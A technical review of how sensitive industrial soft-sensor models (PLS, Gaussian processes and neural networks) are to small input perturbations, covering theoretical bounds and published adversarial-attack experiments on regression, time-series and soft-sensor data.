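PLS chooses the weights of each latent variable to give it a high covariance with the quality variable. The two thermometers have almost the same covariance with it, so the first latent variable is close to their average, and a model with only this latent variable has coefficients near (0.5, 0.5). Only the difference between the readings remains for the second latent variable. With both latent variables, PLS gives the same coefficients as ordinary least squares.

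The variance of the readings is 1.999 along the shared direction but only 0.001 along the difference. Least squares divides a covariance by a variance to get each direction's coefficient, so even a small chance covariance between the difference and the laboratory noise produces a large coefficient. With 20 laboratory samples and a noise standard deviation of 0.5, this error typically adds 2.5 to one thermometer's coefficient and subtracts 2.5 from the other's. About one fit in six would then differ from the average by at least as much as (4, −3) does. With the 181 laboratory values of the Bratislava refinery, the typical error falls to 0.83, and fewer than one fit in 10,000 would differ that much.

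For a single quality variable, adding a latent variable never reduces the L2 norm of b and usually increases the L1 norm. The depropanizer's first seven latent variables leave only 2% of the input variance unexplained, so the coefficient of an eighth would have to be estimated from that 2%. The number of latent variables matters even more in the larger datasets that Kong and colleagues describe, which come from hundreds of sensors.

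The usual safeguard is cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and measures its error on the rest. It excludes latent variables that clearly harm accuracy on normal data. But a pair of inflated coefficients may hardly affect that accuracy, so cross-validation checks sensitivity only indirectly.

### Gaussian processes: length-scale, noise and function norm

The usual kernel for a Gaussian-process model is the squared exponential. With unit variance, the similarity between the current readings x and a training point s is k(x, s) = exp(−‖x − s‖₂²/2ℓ²). The length-scale ℓ sets how far apart two sets of readings can be before the model treats them as unrelated. With a prior mean of zero and N training points s₁ to s_N, the predictive mean is

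f(x) = α₁k(x, s₁) + … + α_N k(x, s_N), where α = (K + σ²I)⁻¹y

Here K holds the similarities between training points, y the laboratory values, σ² the assumed noise variance and I is the identity matrix. Differentiating gives the input gradient:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, sᵢ)(sᵢ − x)/ℓ²

Moving the readings towards a training point increases that point's influence on the estimate, and the sign of αᵢ determines whether the estimate rises or falls. The gradient g changes with the operating point, unlike the gradient of a PLS model.

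A bound that holds everywhere uses the function norm ‖f‖ₖ = √(α′Kα), which measures how strongly the fitted function varies relative to its kernel. Fiedler (2023), in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, proves that an estimate cannot change by more than ‖f‖ₖ times the distance between the two inputs as measured by the kernel. For the squared exponential, that distance is √(2 − 2exp(−‖δ‖₂²/2ℓ²)), which never exceeds ‖δ‖₂/ℓ. Therefore

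|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ₖ ‖δ‖₂/ℓ

A perturbation with an L-infinity budget of ε can have an L2 norm of up to ε√n, so with seven inputs it can shift the Gaussian-process estimate by at most 2.65ε‖f‖ₖ/ℓ. The kernel distance also never exceeds √2, so even a very large perturbation cannot shift the estimate by more than √2‖f‖ₖ, whereas PLS has no such bound.

Fiedler points out that even when a kernel changes at a limited rate, some functions built from it may not. With the kernel exp(−‖x − s‖₂/ℓ), two inputs 0.01ℓ apart have a kernel distance of 0.14, compared with 0.01 for the squared exponential. The same function norm therefore allows a shift 14 times larger.

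An example with one input and two training points shows how the settings interact. The points are 0.1 apart and the true slope is zero, but noise in the analysis gives them laboratory values of −0.2 and +0.2. The table gives the limit ‖f‖ₖ/ℓ and the model's slope midway between the points.

| Length-scale | Noise variance | Slope at the midpoint | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
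| 0.05 | 0 | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 5.4 | 5.8 |

With zero noise variance the model must pass through both values, so its slope is about 4 whatever the length-scale. A realistic noise variance of 0.04 reduces the slope ninefold at the long length-scale, because the model treats the two points almost as repeat measurements and averages them. At the short length-scale it treats them as largely unrelated and still follows each one. A short length-scale therefore removes much of the protection that the noise variance gives.

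The same settings determine how a Gaussian process would use the two thermometers. If the estimate responds to their difference in the same way at every temperature, the model keeps a fraction S/(S + σ²ℓ²) of the least-squares coefficient for the difference, where S, the sum of squared training variation in that direction, is 20 × 0.001 = 0.02. With ℓ = 1 and the correct noise variance of 0.25, it keeps 7%. The coefficients (4, −3) become about (0.76, 0.24), and a budget of 0.1 shifts the estimate by 0.1. If the software sets the noise standard deviation to 0.05 instead of 0.5, the model keeps 89% and the shift is 0.62.

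Software usually chooses the length-scale and noise variance by maximising the likelihood of the training data. With few laboratory samples, a smooth function with much noise and a wiggly function with little noise can be almost equally likely, even though their sensitivities differ greatly.

Far from all the training points, the similarities fall towards zero and the estimate returns to the prior mean. The similarity to a training point three length-scales away is only 0.011. The gradient also vanishes, so the model looks perfectly robust even though its estimate is little more than the average of past laboratory values. The estimate changes most steeply at the edge of the data, where it falls back towards the prior mean. Around a single isolated training point with a noise-free value of 1, the slope peaks at 0.61/ℓ, one length-scale away. A perturbation that pushes readings outside the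 region covered by the training data can therefore cause a large error even if the process itself is not steep there.

### Formal guarantees for Gaussian processes

The function-norm bound covers every operating point at once, so it is often loose at any particular one. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, compute limits for a chosen box of readings, such as every input within ε of its recorded value. For regression, their method works as follows:

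1. For each training point, find simple functions that lie above and below its similarity to every input in the box.
2. Multiply these by the weights αᵢ, swapping the upper and lower functions where the weight is negative, and add them up to bound the predictive mean.
3. Evaluate the model at a point in the box. This shows how far the estimate can actually move, so the true extreme lies between this value and the bound.
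4. If the gap is too wide, split the box in two and repeat, discarding parts that cannot contain the extreme.

The limits are valid whenever the calculation stops, and they come within any chosen tolerance of the true extremes after a finite number of splits. But in the worst case, the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the method suits a debutanizer model with seven inputs much better than a model with hundreds.

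An earlier paper, *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019), covered only classification, and Patanè and colleagues also ran their experiments on classifiers. One of these, a spam filter with 11 inputs, is about the size of a soft sensor. Regression should be faster because it needs bounds only on the predictive mean, while classification also needs bounds on the variance, which take more computation. Across their datasets, classifiers became more robust as fitting of the kernel settings continued. Although this result is for classifiers, it agrees with the calculation above, in which the sensitivity of a Gaussian process depends heavily on its settings.

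The predictive mean alone doesn't show how uncertain a model is, since two models can have the same mean in a box even when one has many training points there and the other has none. *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) accounts for the variance by bounding the probability that the underlying function changes by more than δ anywhere in the box, given the training data. Checking the variance at one point at a time isn't enough. In the paper's illustration, each of ten independent points has an 85% chance of staying below a limit, but the chance that all ten do is only about 20%.

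They tested the bound on a regression problem with 128 noisy samples of a quadratic function of two inputs. The predictive mean is nearly flat and the variance is low around the origin, while the mean changes quickly and the variance is high around (3, 3). For boxes extending 0.1 either side of each point, the bound on the probability of a large change was consistently higher at (3, 3). The experiment cannot separate the effect of the steeper function from that of the sparser data, because both increase the probability.

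### Neural networks: the local gradient and the product of norms

A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay active. With five hidden layers, as in the silicon crystal network of Guo and colleagues, its input gradient is the product

g(x) = w D₅W₅ D₄W₄ D₃W₃ D₂W₂ D₁W₁

Each W is a layer's weight matrix, w holds the output weights, and each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Changing the readings can change the D matrices, and therefore the gradient.

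For a perturbation of finite size, the shift depends on the gradient along the whole path from x to x + δ. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, use the mean value theorem to show that the change in a classifier's outputs is at most the size of the perturbation times the norm of the Jacobian at some point on that path. In networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, they found that this norm averaged 0.14 on the original images and 0.19 on perturbed ones, so a gradient measured at recorded data can understate sensitivity nearby.

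The simplest bound for all inputs multiplies the layers' norms. The spectral norm of a matrix, its largest singular value, is the most it can stretch any list of numbers. A ReLU never increases the distance between two lists, so

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖W₅‖ ‖W₄‖ ‖W₃‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₁‖ ‖δ‖₂

In the small three-input network from the previous section, the hidden layer has a spectral norm of 1.10 and the output weights (3, −2) have a length of 3.61, so the bound is 3.95 times the size of the perturbation. The largest gradient the network can have is 3.0, and its gradient at the starting point was 2.42.

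One reason for the gap is that each factor is the most its layer can stretch any signal, but the output of one layer rarely points in the direction the next layer stretches most. The bound also treats every useful unit as active, although some combinations of units may never be active together. These overestimates multiply with depth. One example is a network with five wide hidden layers of equal size and random weights whose variance is two divided by the layer width, a common initialisation for ReLU networks. Each hidden layer has a spectral norm of about 2.83 but on average leaves the size of the signal unchanged after the ReLU. The bound is then about 2.83⁵ ≈ 180 times the typical gradient.

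The bound can even change when the function doesn't. In the small network, one can multiply the first unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10:

f = 0.3 ReLU(8a − 6b + 1) − 2 ReLU(0.5a + 0.4c − 0.3)

This network gives the same estimate for every input, but its product of norms is 20.2 instead of 3.95. A large product is therefore not evidence that a network is sensitive, although a small product guarantees that it is insensitive.

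### The effect of input dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that vulnerability should grow in proportion to the number of inputs, because an L-infinity attack adds up a contribution from each one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues corrected this by accounting for how networks are initialised. The usual initialisation keeps signals at a steady size by giving a unit with d inputs weights of variance 1/d. A typical weight is then about 1/√d, and the L1 norm of all d weights is about √d. They proved that this square-root growth holds at initialisation for most standard network architectures.

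For a single linear unit with normally distributed weights, the L1 norm averages about 0.8√d. This is 2.1 for a debutanizer model with seven inputs, 3.6 for the sulfur recovery model with 20, and 310 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Input dimension therefore changes the average norm by a factor of less than two between typical soft sensors. Using each variable at four different times doubles √d in the sulfur recovery model.

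Vulnerability need not grow with dimension after training. For example, if a model averages d copies of the same reading, each coefficient is 1/d and the L1 norm is 1 for any d. In the image experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, vulnerability still grew with dimension after ordinary training, but stronger regularisation weakened the effect and eventually removed it.

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, isolated the effect of dimension by shrinking the same photographs to several sizes. Attacks on classifiers became easier as resolution increased, across a range of architectures. A well-known geometric theory predicts this by assuming that the images of each class spread smoothly over a high-dimensional space, so that most lie close to a boundary. But the images in each class became more localised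 as resolution increased, which contradicts this assumption. The paper leaves open whether geometry or network architecture causes the effect. The geometric theory has little bearing on soft sensors, because a regression model has no class boundaries.

### Depth and weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty on squared weights to the training error. In a linear model this is ridge regression, which keeps a fraction S/(S + λ) of the least-squares coefficient in each direction, where λ is the penalty strength. The Gaussian-process formula above has the same form, with σ²ℓ² in place of λ. For the two thermometers with 20 samples and λ = 1, ridge regression keeps 98% of the coefficient for the shared temperature but only 2% of that for the difference, so it mainly removes sensitivity that the data do little to support.

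Depth amplifies the effect of weight changes on the gradient. The silicon crystal network has six sets of weights. If the same units stay active, shrinking every weight by 10% reduces the gradient to 0.9⁶ = 53% of its original size, and growing every weight by 10% increases it by 77%. A linear model's gradient would change by only 10% either way. A deep network's gradient therefore depends strongly on how much the weights are regularised. Adding a layer does not always increase the gradient, however, since extra layers with small weights reduce it.

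A more direct approach is to penalise the gradient itself. Jakubovitz and Giryes did this after ordinary training and reduced the average Jacobian norm on the original digit images from 0.14 to 0.03, with little change in accuracy. The architecture stayed the same, so the reduction came from the training method alone.

Longer training can have the opposite effect. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train after the training loss had reached its minimum could still slightly improve accuracy on test images, but greatly increased the network's gradients. Choosing when to stop by accuracy alone may therefore produce a much more sensitive network for a small gain in accuracy.

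### Necessary and spurious sensitivity

An accurate soft sensor has to be sensitive wherever the process is. For example, a model might estimate pH from the flows of a strong base and a 0.01 mol/L strong acid. Ignoring dilution, the pH is about 4 when the base neutralises 99% of the acid and about 10 when there is 1% too much base. At half neutralisation, adding another 1% of base changes the pH by only 0.01. A correct model must be several hundred times more sensitive near the neutral point, so an attack there will cause a large error even in a perfect model.

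Sensitivity is necessary when the process justifies the response and spurious when it does not. Spurious sensitivity is often in a direction that the training data hardly cover. If both thermometers rise by 0.1, the (0.5, 0.5) and (4, −3) models both raise their estimates by 0.1. The other 0.6 of the second model's worst-case shift comes from its response to disagreement between the thermometers, and is entirely spurious if averaging the readings is correct. The covariance-based budget of Gupta and colleagues discounts this part almost completely, giving a worst-case shift per unit of budget of 1.00 for the first model and 1.01 for the second.

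However, small differences between correlated inputs can be informative. For example, a slight difference between the temperatures on neighbouring trays of a column may carry information about composition. The coefficients (4, −3) could then be right, and the averaging model would be wrong by about 0.16 on normal data. Determining which model is right requires knowledge of the process or enough laboratory samples to measure the effect of the difference, because the correlation between the inputs is not sufficient evidence.

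Nguyen and Raff build the distinction into training. They perturb each training input at random and penalise the change in the model's estimate only if it exceeds the difference between that sample's measured value and its nearest neighbour's. This difference is a rough estimate of how much the true output varies locally. They want a limit for each region because a single limit for the whole model would have to allow for its steepest part and would offer little protection elsewhere. The method could work less well for soft sensors. With 181 laboratory values, the nearest neighbour may be far away, and noise in the analysis can make the limit too large or too small.

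The three model types also treat directions outside the data differently. Imagine that the two thermometers always gave identical readings during training, so the data contain no information about what a disagreement means:

- PLS gives both readings the same coefficient, because they have the same covariance with the quality variable. A small disagreement that leaves their average unchanged has no effect.
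- A Gaussian process with one length-scale for all inputs has no first-order response to disagreement either. Every term of its gradient points from the current readings towards a training point, and at matching readings none of these directions involves a disagreement.
- A network starts with different random weights for the two thermometers. Plain gradient descent then changes both weights of each first-layer unit by the same amount, because their inputs are identical. The original difference between the weights remains, and so does a random response to disagreement.

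Weight decay eventually removes the network's leftover response, but this can take a long time. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001, each update shrinks it by one part in a million, so 90% remains after 100,000 updates. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues observed a similar effect on a larger scale, with gradients much larger on test images than on training images. They suggest that networks return to gradients like those at initialisation outside the training set, though they have not proved it.

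### What depends on the type of model

All three types of model can represent a nearly linear function, and they have the same sensitivity wherever they fit the same one, so no ranking by type holds for every fitted model. For example, the gradient of the PLS model with coefficients (4, −3) has an L1 norm of 7, while that of the small nonlinear network never exceeds 4.2.

Some differences follow from the type of model alone. A PLS model has the same sensitivity everywhere, so it cannot match a process that is steep in one region and flat in another. It will be too sensitive in the flat region, not sensitive enough in the steep one, or both. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel has a limit on how far its prediction can shift in total, and it loses its sensitivity far from the training data. A neural network has neither restriction.

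The claim that deep networks are more sensitive than PLS or Gaussian processes is about how people usually fit these models. If engineers limit the number of latent variables in PLS, estimate the Gaussian process's noise variance realistically and train networks with little weight decay, there is good reason to expect more spurious sensitivity in the networks. Theory does not predict how much more, so that has to be measured. Comparisons also need to account for accuracy, because a network that models a steep process better than PLS may be more sensitive for that reason.

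## Controlled experiments on general regression data

Researchers have measured how far gradient attacks can move the estimates of regression networks trained on data about subjects such as house prices, wine and air traffic. Like soft sensors, these networks take a list of numbers as input and usually output one number.

### Six tasks under one protocol

Nguyen and Raff ran an early controlled test in 2018. They trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs, as wide as the input, on six tasks from five datasets, and retrained each network six times from new random weights. They attacked the normalised test inputs with FGSM and ten-step PGD, both with a perturbation budget of 0.1. PGD raised the mean squared error from 14.7 to 48.9 for Boston house prices, from 1,840 to 2,010 for the number of murders in a community, and from 0.000338 to 0.0173 for the decay coefficient of a ship's gas-turbine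 compressor.

The compressor's squared error grew 51-fold, but its RMSE grew only about sevenfold. The table gives the square roots of the mean squared errors.

| Quantity estimated | Inputs | Clean RMSE | RMSE, FGSM | RMSE, PGD | PGD ÷ clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House price ($1,000s) | 13 | 3.83 | 6.95 | 6.99 | 1.8 |
| Murders | 101 | 42.9 | 44.8 | 44.8 | 1.05 |
| Position of a CT slice | 384 | 9.70 | 22.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
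| Malware risk score | 482 | 0.259 | 0.527 | 0.567 | 2.2 |
| Compressor decay | 16 | 0.0184 | 0.131 | 0.132 | 7.2 |
| Turbine decay | 16 | 0.0118 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 9.7 |

The number of inputs doesn't explain this order. The two largest ratios belong to networks with 16 inputs, while the murder network has 101 and its error hardly changed.

### Why some ratios are so large

The same shift gives a larger error ratio in a more accurate model. A shift of 0.1 away from the true value doubles a clean error of 0.1 but multiplies a clean error of 0.001 by 101, and the ratio grows without limit as clean error approaches zero.

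Another problem with the ship results is that the clean errors, though small, are large relative to the ranges of the quantities being predicted. The simulated compressor coefficient runs only from 0.95 to 1, in equal steps, so a model that always output the average would have an RMSE of about 0.015. The network's clean RMSE of 0.018 is worse. The turbine coefficient runs from 0.975 to 1, and its network also does worse than a constant (0.012 against 0.0075). The two highest ratios in the study therefore come from networks that had learned little of use about their targets. The compressor network's RMSE of 0.13 under attack is also more than twice the coefficient's whole range, so clipping the estimates to possible values would remove most of the error added by the attack.

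The murder network has the opposite problem. Its ratio is low because its clean error is high. Nguyen and Raff also trained a version with their penalty on unstable estimates, described in the previous section. That version's RMSE was 15.9 on clean data and 16.9 under PGD, a ratio of 1.07. Judged by the ratio, it is slightly less robust than the undefended network, although its error under attack is less than half as large.

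The comparison is fairer for house prices, because the penalty left the clean error almost unchanged. The squared error under PGD fell from 48.9 to 25.0, so much of the ordinary network's sensitivity did not improve its accuracy on test data. For CT slices, the penalty reduced the RMSE under attack from 22.8 to 17.9 but harmed clean accuracy more, raising the clean RMSE from 9.7 to 12.0.

Retraining alone also changes the ratios. The turbine network's clean squared error averaged 0.000139 over the six runs, with a standard deviation of 0.000089, so another set of random weights could give a quite different ratio even with the same data and architecture.

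Nguyen and Raff plotted the error under PGD against each point's distance to its nearest neighbour and found no particular relationship. On the ship data, the largest errors occurred only at points with close neighbours. This is some evidence against the idea that attacks work mainly by exploiting sparsely covered regions of the input space, where a network has little data to constrain it. However, distance to one neighbour is a crude measure of coverage when there are hundreds of inputs.

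### How nearly linear the networks were

For five of the six tasks, PGD raised the RMSE by less than 1% more than FGSM did. This is consistent with the networks being close to linear within the budget, since FGSM is exact for a linear model. A network with one hidden layer also has fewer opportunities for its gradient to change direction than a deep one.

Both attacks could have missed the worst case, even though their results agree. They started from the original inputs and followed the gradient of the squared error, so they usually pushed the estimate in the same direction and may not have found a larger error in the opposite direction.

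Malware was the exception, with an RMSE 8% higher under PGD. Its result for a defence that penalises the gradient was also suspicious. The defended network had a mean squared error of 0.169 under FGSM but only 0.157 under PGD, although both attacks had the same budget. The true worst case must be at least as bad as FGSM's result, so PGD did not find it, and part of the defence's apparent success may be due to the attack's failure.

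### Gradient attacks against random changes

Nguyen and Raff did not test random perturbations, so their results can't distinguish sensitivity to deliberately chosen errors from sensitivity to errors in general. Gupta and colleagues compared random perturbations with their Jacobian attack. Three of their four datasets are public, and the networks trained on them estimate a power plant's hourly electrical output from four ambient variables, a red wine's quality score from 11 measurements, and an abalone's age from eight variables, mostly body measurements. The fourth dataset, which they call industrial, comes from flight control, not process plants. It contains about 3.7 million records, and the network trained on it uses 14 variables to refine an initial estimate of a flight's arrival time.

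The networks ranged from two hidden layers of ten and six units for the power plant to four layers of 256 units for abalone. The random perturbations were drawn from Gaussian, uniform and two-valued distributions and rescaled to the same budget as the attack. The table gives mean absolute errors and average shifts for an L2 budget of 0.1 on standardised inputs. Its random case is Gaussian noise.

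| Dataset | Clean error | Error, random | Error, attack | Shift, random | Shift, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 0.0064 | 0.0065 | 0.0103 | 0.0013 | 0.0040 |
| Red wine | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Abalone | 1.68 | 1.68 | 2.40 | 0.05 | 0.72 |
| Flights | 0.0092 | 0.0096 | 0.0209 | 0.0026 | 0.0118 |

Random perturbations shifted the estimates but hardly changed the average error, because they moved some estimates towards the true value and others away from it. The attack always moved estimates away from the true value. For abalone, the clean error of 1.68 plus the shift of 0.72 equals the error under attack, 2.40, and in the other three rows the sum matches to within 0.01.

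Doubling the budget roughly doubled the shift, from 0.0040 to 0.0080 for the power plant and from 0.0118 to 0.0240 for flights. Both this and the similarity between FGSM and PGD suggest that the networks were nearly linear over these distances.

Linear theory is less accurate at predicting how much larger the attack's shift is than that of random noise. For a linear model with the same L2 limit in every direction, the attack's shift should be about 2.4 times the average random shift with four inputs and about four times with 11. The measured ratios were about three for both the power plant and wine. For abalone, which has eight inputs, the ratio was 14, while theory predicts less than four. A possible explanation is the covariance-based budget that Gupta and colleagues' method allows, which permits larger changes in directions where inputs normally vary together, as an abalone's length and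 weight do. Strong curvature in the four-layer network could also contribute.

The attack's advantage over random noise also depends heavily on the norm. On the flight data, an L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 shifted the estimate 2.2 times as far as two-valued noise, which also moves every input by the full budget but with random signs. On the same network, an attack with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of all the changes, shifted the estimate 13 times as far as the noise. The ratio is larger under L1 because the attack can put the whole budget into the most influential input, while the noise spreads it over all of them.

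Gupta and colleagues repeated the attack on fewer inputs. Leaving out one of the power plant's four variables reduced the shift from 0.0040 to 0.0034. For wine, attacking eight inputs instead of 11 increased the shift from 0.12 to 0.13. A true worst-case shift cannot increase when fewer inputs are attacked under the same budget, so either the first-order attack missed the worst case or leaving inputs out changed the covariance-based budget.

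They also retrained the networks with a limit on each layer's spectral norm. The shift caused by the attack fell from 0.12 to 0.017 for wine and from 0.36 to 0.11 for abalone (at half the budget in the table), but only from 0.0040 to 0.0039 for the power plant. The architectures stayed the same, so the results support the theoretical argument that training can matter as much as model type. But the comparison omits the constrained networks' errors on clean data, so some of the reduction for wine could come from a network that responded too little to its inputs to predict quality well.

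### Models that read sequences

Soft sensors that use past readings resemble forecasting models more than models of wine or house prices. Research on attacking such models is recent. *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (2020) reports finding no earlier work on attacking deep regression models with several input series. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)* (2020) adapted FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM) to networks that estimate a machine's remaining useful life from its sensors. BIM is PGD started from the original readings.

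The largest error ratios come from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* They tested six forecasting models pretrained on large collections of series, and measured the increase in error divided by the clean error, averaged over several perturbation budgets. Under PGD, this ratio ranged from 15 to 49 across eight datasets for TimesFM, but never exceeded 1.7 for the other three models they attacked with PGD. They warn that the ratio can overstate the harm when clean error is very low, and also plot absolute errors.

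These budgets are also much larger than Nguyen and Raff's. Zhang and colleagues multiply an epsilon of 0.25 to 1 by the variance of the input series. An epsilon of 1 therefore lets each attacked point move by one standard deviation if the series has unit variance, but by three if its standard deviation is 3. Results averaged over such budgets are a poor guide to the effect of small instrument errors.

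The TimeMoE model looked robust to PGD, which increased its error by 4% to 81%. But a simpler attack, which tries preset changes without using gradients and keeps those that increase the error, had a larger effect on all eight datasets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's gating, which sends each input to a few specialised subnetworks, disrupts the gradient. The PGD result therefore understates the model's sensitivity, as expected from the earlier section on gradient attacks.

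Zhang and colleagues' finding on input length is more directly relevant to soft sensors. They extended the history that the models read from 128 to 512 points and let PGD change half of the points. The longer history improved clean accuracy, but the error under attack grew more than sevenfold. This is partly because the attack budget grew with the input, so PGD could change four times as many points. Adding lagged readings to a soft sensor also gives an attack more inputs to change, although usually a handful rather than hundreds.

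Other forecasting experiments differ widely. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (2024) tested an encoder-decoder LSTM (a network that carries information from one time step to the next) on data from hard disks. Perturbation budgets (epsilon) of 0.05 to 0.2 increased the model's error by only 0.92% to 3.87% under FGSM and 1.12% to 4.7% under BIM. The paper describes the model as inherently robust at these budgets and raises epsilon to between 3 and 11. Such values would make no sense for inputs scaled from 0 to 1, so the hard-disk inputs may cover a much wider range, and the original budgets may have been tiny in comparison.

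At the other extreme, *MorphStrata* (2026) reports that BIM with a budget of 0.5 drove an undefended forecaster's RMSE to 3.865 on a dataset labelled AEP, compared with 0.079 for a defence that uses a group of varied models. The difference between the two forecasters may partly depend on how well the attack transfers between models. The result shows that iterative attacks can greatly increase error with a large budget, but not how much they would increase it with the budget of 0.05 that Guo and colleagues used for silicon crystal growth.

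PGD may not be the strongest attack on sequence models. In *A Novel Adversarial Attack Method for Time-Series Regression Models*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train an attack on N-CMAPSS, a NASA dataset on aircraft engines. They report that it was more effective than FGSM and PGD, even though it uses only forward passes through the model and no gradients.

### How thin the regression evidence is

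Experiments like these are unusual in research on tabular data. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) found 53 papers that proposed 61 attacks, 58 of which addressed only classification. The three exceptions are the Jacobian attack of Gupta and colleagues, an iterative gradient attack by Kong and Ge, and a method that covers both classification and regression. Dyrmishi and colleagues suggest that the reasons may be that regression datasets are scarcer, attackers have fewer reasons to target regression models, and classification is simpler to study.

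This count leaves out some relevant work. The review covers only papers that propose new attacks, not those that focus on defences or test models with existing attacks, so Nguyen and Raff's study would not qualify. The search also required the phrase "tabular data", which many forecasting papers don't use. Even so, three out of 61 is a very small share, and there is still no standard benchmark for comparing results across regression models.

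Legashev, Zhigalov and Parfenov (2025), in *Analysis of the vulnerability of machine learning regression models to adversarial attacks*, used FGSM on simulated 5G data, and the mean squared error of a linear regression rose 33%, from 38.51 to 51.40. They describe this as poisoning the source data for training. The increase therefore doesn't measure how a fixed model responds to changed readings at run time, and it can't serve as a linear baseline for the neural network results.

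### Why the ratios do not transfer to a plant

Gupta and colleagues showed that a perturbation computed from a regression network's gradient does several times more damage than random noise of the same size, even when the network has only four inputs. Like Nguyen and Raff, they also found that the penalties or limits applied during training can greatly change the damage. Neither study fitted PLS or Gaussian-process models to the same data, so these results cannot show whether neural networks are more or less vulnerable than those alternatives.

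The error ratios transfer much less well to soft sensors. Nguyen and Raff obtained ratios from 1.05 to 9.7 under a single protocol, and there is no principled way to decide which of their six tasks a distillation column most resembles. Laboratory noise would also lower the ratio by raising the apparent clean error, so if two plants used the same model, the one with noisier laboratory data would seem to have the more robust soft sensor.

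The inputs differ as well. In Nguyen and Raff's data, 65% of the CT slice entries and 89% of the malware entries were zero, and the attacks could change all of them at once. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that a norm measures only numerical closeness, not whether a changed record is still valid. The equivalent requirement in a plant is that the readings still satisfy mass and energy balances, and none of these attacks had to meet it.

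Engineers also have fewer labelled samples. The Bratislava refinery had 181 laboratory values, whereas the CT network had 53,500 records for training and testing, and the flight network trained on 2.2 million. With so few samples, a network's response to unusual combinations of readings depends more on its regularisation and random starting weights. An engineer would have to measure the shift on the plant's own fitted model, with a separate perturbation limit for each instrument in its physical units.

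## Controlled experiments on industrial soft sensors

Few research groups have computed adversarial perturbations for industrial soft sensors. Some of them aimed for a wrong estimate that an operator would believe rather than the largest possible error, and this limited how large the error could be. In the experiments below, the rise in average error ranges from 8% to more than ninefold.

### Attacks designed for soft sensors

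Kong and Ge began this research with a soft sensor for ammonia synthesis. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural-Network-Based Soft Sensors*, they report that existing attacks have defects in this setting and propose attacking the output directly. Such an attack needs no laboratory value and lets the experimenter choose its direction.

The direction of the error matters because overestimates and underestimates lead to different decisions. Guo and colleagues write that false estimates in the ammonia process could lead engineers to cut the feed unnecessarily or lower the reaction temperature by mistake. These are predictions about how people and controllers would respond, which can't be tested by attacking a model's inputs and measuring only how its estimate changes.

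Kong and Ge also claim that their attacks are harder to notice than earlier ones. But when Guo and colleagues later ran the iterative version, iterative directly attack output (IDAO), on their silicon crystal model, it shifted the estimates so far that they judged it impractical as an attack. For measuring sensitivity, however, a large shift is more informative than a subtle one.

Later papers propose other targets for the estimate. Guo, Liu and Liu (2024) designed a knowledge-guided attack that uses a mechanistic model, built from physical knowledge of the process, as its reference for a reasonable estimate. *Adversarial Attacks for Neural Network-Based Industrial Soft Sensors* (Chen, Zhu and He, 2024) introduced a "mirror output attack" and a "translation mirror output attack", which apparently, from their names, aim for a reflection of the normal estimates and a shifted reflection. Jiang,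 Fan and colleagues (2026) based a multi-target attack on diffusion models, which generate samples by gradually removing noise.

A target limits how much error an attack can cause. Suppose a concentration varies around 2.0% and a mirror attack reflects the estimate about that level. An accurate estimate of 2.3% becomes 1.7%, an error of 0.6 percentage points, but an estimate of 2.0% does not change. On a steady process, where estimates stay close to 2.0%, a perfectly successful attack would cause almost no error, however sensitive the model. The error indicates the limit of the model's sensitivity only when the attack falls short of its target.

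### Silicon crystal growth

The quality variable in Guo and colleagues' study is V/G, where V is the speed at which a machine pulls a silicon crystal out of the melt and G is the temperature gradient at the surface where the crystal grows. Keeping V/G within a normal range limits defects in the crystal. Hardware sensors cannot measure V/G stably for long because the furnace has high temperatures and strong magnetic fields.

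The soft sensor has eight inputs, all scaled from 0 to 1: the crystal's diameter, rising speed and rotation speed, the crucible's rising speed and rotation speed, the main heater's power, and the temperatures of the heating element and the liquid surface.

One of these inputs, the crystal's rising speed, is essentially V itself. A correct model must respond to it, because a 1% increase in V raises V/G by 1% if G stays the same. Suppose the recorded speeds ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 mm per minute. A perturbation of 0.05 would then change the speed reading by 0.02 mm per minute, or 2% of a typical value, and even a perfect soft sensor would be wrong by 2%. Any model that uses this reading therefore has some unavoidable error under attack.

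Guo and colleagues trained the original network on 10,000 samples, with 2,000 more for validation and 400 for testing. The substitute network they used for transfer attacks has three hidden layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. It has 3,201 parameters, a little over half as many as the original, but nearly the same accuracy. The table gives the original network's MAE.

| Attack | MAE | MAE ÷ clean MAE |
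|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0012 | 1.0 |
| Momentum | 0.0031 | 2.6 |
| RNAA | 0.0032 | 2.7 |
| Knowledge-guided | 0.0041 | 3.4 |
| IDAO | 0.0114 | 9.5 |

The paper gives step settings only for the momentum attack, whose 20 steps of 0.0025 limit each change to 0.05. The other attacks may have had different limits, which could explain some of the difference between the rows.

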